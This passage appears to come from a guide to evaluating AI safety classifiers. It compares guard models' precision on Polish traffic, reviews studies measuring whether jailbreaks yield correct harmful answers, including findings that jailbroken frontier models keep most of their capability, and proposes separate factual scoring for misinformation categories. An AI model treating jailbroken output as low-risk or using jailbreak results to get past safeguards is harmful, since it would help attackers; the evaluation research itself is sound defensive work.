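| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 7.82% |

The smaller Bielik Guard model has by far the best precision among the classifiers from different developers. It raised only 85 flags, so the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 67% to 86%, but the whole range is still well above the others. On real traffic, the model's precision was about 21 points lower than the 98.5% it had on a benchmark of 520 toxic prompts.

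The published false positive rates, which range from 0.63% to 17.17%, are shares of all 3,000 prompts, because nobody knows how many of them were harmless. The usual rate, which is a share of harmless prompts only, would probably differ little, since harmful prompts seem to be rare in this traffic.

Bielik Guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard made almost the same number of correct flags, and Bielik Guard made far fewer false ones. These counts aren't a fair comparison of how much harm the classifiers caught or how many mistakes they made, because each classifier's policy defines a correct flag differently. Bielik Guard has a category for vulgar language, so a prompt full of swear words can count as a correct flag for it and as a false positive for a classifier whose policy allows swearing. A policy that forbids easily recognised words also makes high precision easier to achieve.

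Bielik Guard's developers argue that the precision figures are still meaningful in absolute terms. They point out that 92% of the prompts that the smaller Llama Guard model flags are safe under its own policy, so it is clearly flagging too much Polish text. This is a good argument against using that model in Polish at its default threshold. It is a weaker argument for choosing Bielik Guard, because the developers acknowledge that part of the gap may come from differences between the taxonomies.

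The comparison also shows that a classifier can gain precision but miss more harmful content. Version 1.0 of the smaller Bielik Guard model made 110 flags, 74 of them correct. For version 1.1, the developers changed how readily the model flags crime. This removed 17 false flags but also eight correct ones, so the newer version found 11% less harmful content in the same traffic. On the benchmark of toxic prompts, nearly all of which concern crime, recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

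An operator choosing among these classifiers could have annotators judge every prompt that any of them flagged, using the operator's own policy. Dividing each classifier's correct flags by the total number of harmful prompts found would give an upper limit on its recall. For example, if the classifiers together found 100 prompts that broke the policy and one of them caught 66, its recall would be at most 66%, and lower if all of them missed other harmful prompts. Annotating a random sample of the unflagged prompts would help estimate how much lower.

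## When facts must be checked as well

Every score discussed so far compares a classifier's decisions with labels for intent or content. If those labels don't cover factual accuracy, two errors can occur. An evaluator may count a reply as harmful help even though its instructions would not work, and a classifier may pass a false claim because it is calmly worded or fits no policy category.

### Harmful answers that are wrong

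Researchers who test jailbreaks usually count an attack as successful if an automatic judge decides that the model complied. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argued that many of these successes were fabrications that would help nobody. They described four types:

- The reply contradicts the request. A model asked for hateful text, for example, argues against hatred.
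- The reply starts on the subject and drifts to something unrelated.
- The reply gives instructions that are factually wrong.
- The reply is incoherent or repetitive.

A careful reader can usually recognise three of these from the text alone. Only the wrong instructions require outside knowledge.

Mei and colleagues built a stricter evaluation, BabyBLUE, which starts with HarmBench's classifier and runs further checks on the replies it flags as harmful. Depending on the subject, these checks test whether the reply is coherent, whether any code in it runs and whether its statements agree with experts' reference answers. On 100 requests written or adapted for the purpose, the extra checks cut the average attack success rates for four small models by 45% to 61%. For Vicuna 7B, the rate fell from 49% to 24%.

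Experts reviewed 200 replies to check whether the removed successes were spurious. HarmBench's classifier counted 110 replies as harmful, and the experts agreed on 70 (64% precision). BabyBLUE counted 79, and the experts agreed on 68 (86%). The extra checks therefore removed 29 wrong verdicts and lost only two right ones. HarmBench's classifier probably does better on ordinary requests, because half of the replies answered requests chosen for being hard to judge. Its 40 mistakes could be of any of the four types, so they do not show how often a reply was factually wrong.

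*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as successful only if the reply is relevant to the harmful aim, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to act on. The paper's system, SEAV, splits a reply into steps and searches the web for evidence on each one. It then labels each step as correct and relevant, correct but irrelevant, or not factual. A language model combines these labels into a score between 0 and 1, and any score above 0.25 counts as a success. On three of four public benchmarks, SEAV reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes as invalid.

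Ordinary judges often miss such errors. Wu and colleagues collected 154 replies in which a model deliberately gave a wrong answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. The table shows how many of these each method counted as successful jailbreaks. All the methods used the same underlying model.

| Method | Counted as successful |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 57.8% |
| The same judge with web search | 57.1% |
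| StrongREJECT, an older scoring method | 95.5% |
| JADES, which splits a reply into parts | 79.2% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

Adding web search or fact-checking to an existing method made little difference. SEAV did better but still accepted more than two-fifths of the replies. Nobody checked that each reply was wrong, so some of the accepted replies may contain correct information that the model failed to falsify.

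SEAV may also mark a step as invalid because a detail is correct but obscure, since it treats a step as valid only if the search results support it. The share of invalid replies could therefore be too high in specialist subjects, where an evaluator most needs to know whether the instructions work.

*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also proposes judging replies for accuracy and substance by comparing them with a reference answer. The method uses language models to write the reference answers, because writing them by hand is too slow when there are many replies to check. However, a reference answer may contain the same mistake as the reply, because language models' errors are correlated.

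### Testing accuracy on harmless questions

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided having to judge dangerous instructions by using subjects with known answers, mainly mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They made models refuse questions on these subjects, for example by training a model not to answer any mathematics questions. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were right.

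Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of a model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀

*A*₀ is the accuracy of the original model, which does not refuse the subject. *A*₁ is the accuracy of the answers the model gives after a jailbreak, excluding refusals, so the tax measures the quality of the answers and not how often the attack works.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by as much as 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, but one jailbreak cut that by 91% in relative terms, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. How often a jailbreak got answers did not predict whether those answers were right. Some jailbreaks got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%.

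For most of the jailbreaks in that study, the tax was about as high on the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, as on the smaller ones.

Results from 2026 are different. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. Opus 4.6 lost about 2% under the most effective attack against Anthropic's deployed safeguards. Zhu and colleagues expect future models to keep even more of their ability, and they advise developers against safety arguments that rely on jailbroken models giving poor answers.

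Losses were still larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average.

The two studies are not directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues tested only one family of models and left out the type of jailbreak that did the most damage in the earlier study. Both studies assume that a model loses about as much accuracy on harmful questions as on harmless ones.

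Multiple-choice questions, which Zhu and colleagues used throughout, can understate how much knowledge a model has lost. Guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time, so a model with a normal accuracy of 80% would still score 25% after losing all its knowledge, a measured loss of only 69%. An attacker who needs complete instructions has no options to guess from.

The later results also affect how to interpret the reclassified successes in Wu and colleagues' study. The study used public benchmarks from 2024 and 2025, so most of the replies probably came from older models. An evaluator should not assume that a quarter or half of a current model's harmful replies are useless.

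### Policy violations and practical help

A count of harmful replies measures how often a model broke the policy. It does not measure how much help an attacker got.

Suppose an older model answers 40% of harmful requests, and 30% of its answers are correct. An attacker then gets a correct answer to 12% of requests. A newer model answers 20%, but 92% of its answers are correct, so the attacker gets a correct answer to 18.4%. The newer model breaks the policy half as often but gives the attacker about 50% more correct answers.

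The same problem affects comparisons between classifiers. Suppose a test set contains 200 forbidden replies about fraud, and specialists find that 50 of them describe a method that would work. Two classifiers each catch 160 of the 200, so both have a recall of 80%. But the first classifier's 40 misses include 30 of the working methods, while the second's include only four, so their recall on working methods is 40% and 92% respectively. The first classifier may be reacting mainly to dramatic wording, since competent instructions can be dry and technical.

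Wrong answers should still be blocked, because faulty instructions can injure people and an operator may want to stop every attempt, whether or not the answer would work. Wu and colleagues also count a wrong answer to a harmful request as a policy failure, and offer their validity check as an addition to policy scoring.

Mei and colleagues go further and argue that safety work should focus on replies that are factually correct or that someone could act on. That may be a sensible way to spend limited research time, but it would make a poor labelling rule. If a developer relabelled wrong answers as harmless, the classifier would be trained to pass the same kind of reply when a better model gets the facts right. It is better to keep the content label and record separately whether the reply is factually correct.

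### False claims in calm language

The second error concerns falsehoods that look harmless. For *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false and rewrote each as a request for an article. They then replaced the names of countries, cities and people with placeholders, so that they could make the same claim about other places. This gave them 440 templates in eight languages, which they filled in for countries around the world to produce 669,280 requests.

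Many of the requests contain nothing hostile. One template asks for an article about two cases of Marburg virus, which causes a deadly fever, in a named country.

Khan and colleagues ran three generations of Llama Guard on all the requests and also tested a version of ShieldGemma. The table shows the share of requests each classifier flagged. The last row is the simple average across the eight languages.

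| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% | 6% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% | 4% |
| French | 1.5% | 8.3% | 37.8% | 4% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% | 5% |
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% | 3% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 5% |
| Nepali | 0.2% | 4.0% | 42.2% | 2% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 0% |
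| **Average** | 1.7% | 6.0% | 36.8% | 3.6% |

Khan and colleagues attribute Llama Guard 3's much higher figures mainly to a new defamation category. Llama Guard 3 flagged half of the requests in Urdu but fewer than a tenth of the same requests in Igbo.

They argue that a classifier should flag all of these requests. But many of the claims fit none of Llama Guard 3's categories. One request is for an article about full-time jobs falling throughout Joe Biden's presidency. The article could mislead readers, but it describes an economic trend and defames nobody. Llama Guard 3 is right to pass this request under its own policy, though an operator whose policy forbids misinformation would count that decision as a miss.

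Khan and colleagues gave ShieldGemma a policy that prohibits demonstrably false claims, but it still flagged only 6% of the English requests, so a missing category cannot explain its results. The model may have failed to detect that the claims were false. It may also have applied the policy literally, since the policy forbids text that contains false claims, not requests for such text.

The results do not show that Llama Guard 3 can distinguish false claims from true ones. Khan and colleagues report no results for requests based on true claims, so the false positive rate is unknown. If Llama Guard 3 also flagged 37% of requests for accurate articles on similar subjects, its flags would not indicate whether a claim was true. The researchers had collected 400 true claims from the same fact-checkers for another experiment, and running the classifiers on those would have shown whether they can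 make the distinction.

Some of the filled-in claims may also be true by accident. Two people checked 50 random requests and agreed that two could be read as true. The 95% interval for the share of such requests in the whole set is about 0.5% to 14%, so they cannot explain why the classifiers passed most of the requests. A more important limitation is that the 669,280 requests repeat only 440 templates, so they give much less information about misinformation in general than the same number of separate claims would.

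Reading a request more closely cannot establish whether its claims are true, just as it cannot establish intent. A report of two Marburg cases in a country may be false in March and true in April, with the same wording. The person requesting an article about the cases may also sincerely believe the claim, in which case there is no harmful intent to detect.

Khan and colleagues built a system that retrieved five documents for each request and labelled the claim factual or non-factual before the model wrote anything. This cut the rate at which the model wrote false articles by up to 53%, but the model also wrote far fewer true ones. The instructions didn't cover cases where the documents neither supported nor contradicted the claim, and in those cases the system tended to choose "non-factual".

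The system's accuracy was highest for claims about the United States and low for requests in Igbo, which is less common on the web. An operator who relied on such a system could block accurate news most often in the languages and regions with the least online coverage.

### How policies define misinformation

Some policies define misinformation largely by the attitude of the text. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that grades harmful replies on four levels of severity. For misinformation, the levels from lowest to highest are educational discussion of a rumour, general discussion of how people spread falsehoods, detailed instructions for spreading them, and text that promotes or endorses false beliefs.

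The rubric uses seven considerations to determine severity in every category. They include the intention behind the reply, its attitude towards the harm, how many people it could affect and whether it presents facts or opinions, but not whether it is true. An objective tone generally counts towards a lower level, so an invented statistic in neutral prose could get a milder grade than an angry but sincere opinion. The top level does include authentic-looking material that spreads false news, so an annotator who knew that the statistic was invented could still grade it severely, but the rubric does not explain how to check whether a statistic is real.

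Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's definition requires the content to be false, but it covers only widely believed narratives that others have already debunked and that people spread intentionally to advance a harmful agenda. It excludes lesser-known falsehoods and factual errors that result from a model's limitations.

This rule is practical because annotators can look up a famous conspiracy theory. But it excludes a new rumour until someone has debunked it, and it would also exclude the dangerous advice about preserving beans in the earlier example. Language-model judges often disagreed with people on this category, so even the narrower definition was hard to apply.

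In English and US law, a true statement is generally not defamation, however much it damages someone's reputation. Suppose two replies use the same words to report that an accountant was convicted of theft, but each names a different accountant. If only the first accountant was convicted, only the second reply is defamatory, and an annotator needs the court records to tell them apart. A classifier without such records can learn what accusations look like, but it will tend to flag accurate crime reporting and miss politely worded false accusations.

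The three definitions need different evidence. An annotator can judge endorsement from the text, can find a debunked narrative in a fact-checker's archive, and may have to investigate an accusation against a private person. If an evaluation combines all three in one "misinformation" score, readers can't tell which task the classifier can do.

### Reporting two scores

An evaluator can handle truth separately without changing the rest of the evaluation:

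1. List the categories whose definition depends on truth. A simple test is to ask whether an item's label would change if its main claim turned out to be true. It would for defamation, health misinformation and false information about voting. It would not for threats, slurs or sexual content. For instructions on fraud or weapons, the label stays the same, but accuracy affects how much help the reply gives.

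2. Score every category against the policy labels in the usual way. For the categories on the list, add a separate factual score: the share of false claims that the classifier flags and the share of true claims that it flags.

3. Send a random sample to specialists, choosing its size as for a label audit. The sample should include items that the classifier passed, and the specialists should not see its decisions. They need to know both the subject and the language. For each claim, they should record the evidence and the date, since the answer can change.

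4. Allow "cannot verify" as an answer. A specialist who has to choose between true and false may call a claim false merely because evidence is missing, as Khan and colleagues' retrieval system did.

5. Where checking would be dangerous, estimate accuracy on harmless stand-ins instead.

In this invented example, a classifier screens 400 replies about health. Annotators without medical training have labelled replies as misinformation if they insistently push a surprising claim. Specialists then check whether each reply is true.

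| Specialists' finding | Wording | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Insistent | 50 | 46 |
| False | Calm | 100 | 8 |
| True | Insistent | 40 | 34 |
| True | Calm | 180 | 4 |
| Cannot verify | Insistent | 10 | 8 |
| Cannot verify | Calm | 20 | 0 |

The annotators labeled 100 replies as misinformation, and the classifier flags 88 of them. It also flags 12 of the other 300. This gives it a category score of 88% recall and a 4% false positive rate, which looks good.

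The factual score is much worse. The classifier flags 54 of the 150 false replies (36%) and 38 of the 220 true ones (17%). It catches an excited post about a miracle cure but passes a calm paragraph that gives the wrong maximum dose of a medicine. It also blocks an urgent warning about a drug that the manufacturer has recalled.

The classifier missed most of the false replies, however the 30 that the specialists could not verify are counted. If the eight of those that it flagged were false and the other 22 true, it would have caught 62 of 158 false replies, or 39%. If the eight were true and the 22 false, it would have caught 54 of 172, or 31%.

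More training on the same labels would not fix this, because the classifier already reproduces them well. The operator could send health claims to a separate fact-checking step, or keep the classifier and rename the category "insistent health claims" so people don't mistake it for a test of accuracy.

Health claims are usually safe to check. For weapons or dangerous chemicals, an evaluator can avoid checking the replies themselves by using the method of Nikolić and colleagues and measuring how accurately a jailbroken model answers harmless questions of similar difficulty. Suppose the model gets 85% of those questions right, and 20 forbidden replies get past the classifier in a test. If the accuracy carries over, about 17 of the 20 replies are correct.

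Stand-ins are also useful for testing the fact-checking method. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to guides and reordered the steps of each in two ways. The first new order still worked, but the second put at least one step before something it depended on. A good checker should accept the original and the first reordering but reject the second.

SEAV accepted 136 of the 137 originals. It rejected 61.0% of the unworkable versions of these guides, but also 9.6% of the workable ones. Wu and colleagues say that no other method they tested combined a low false-alarm rate with a substantial ability to detect broken procedures. However, the language-model judge with web search rejected 81.7% of the unworkable versions and 13.3% of the workable ones, counting only guides whose originals it had accepted. Its main weakness was that it accepted only 60 of the 137 originals, perhaps because its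 task was to look for successful jailbreaks and the guides were harmless. A language model decided which steps depended on which, so some of the "unworkable" versions may work.

A stand-in is more informative when it is closer to the harmful task. Multiple-choice questions about biology mainly test whether a model recognises the right answer, while someone following instructions needs a complete procedure with the steps in a workable order. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on reasoning and agent tasks, which suggests that the two kinds of test can give quite different results. For a category such as weapons, an evaluator should therefore use harmless procedures of similar length and technical difficulty, and have specialists mark each one as they would mark the real instructions.
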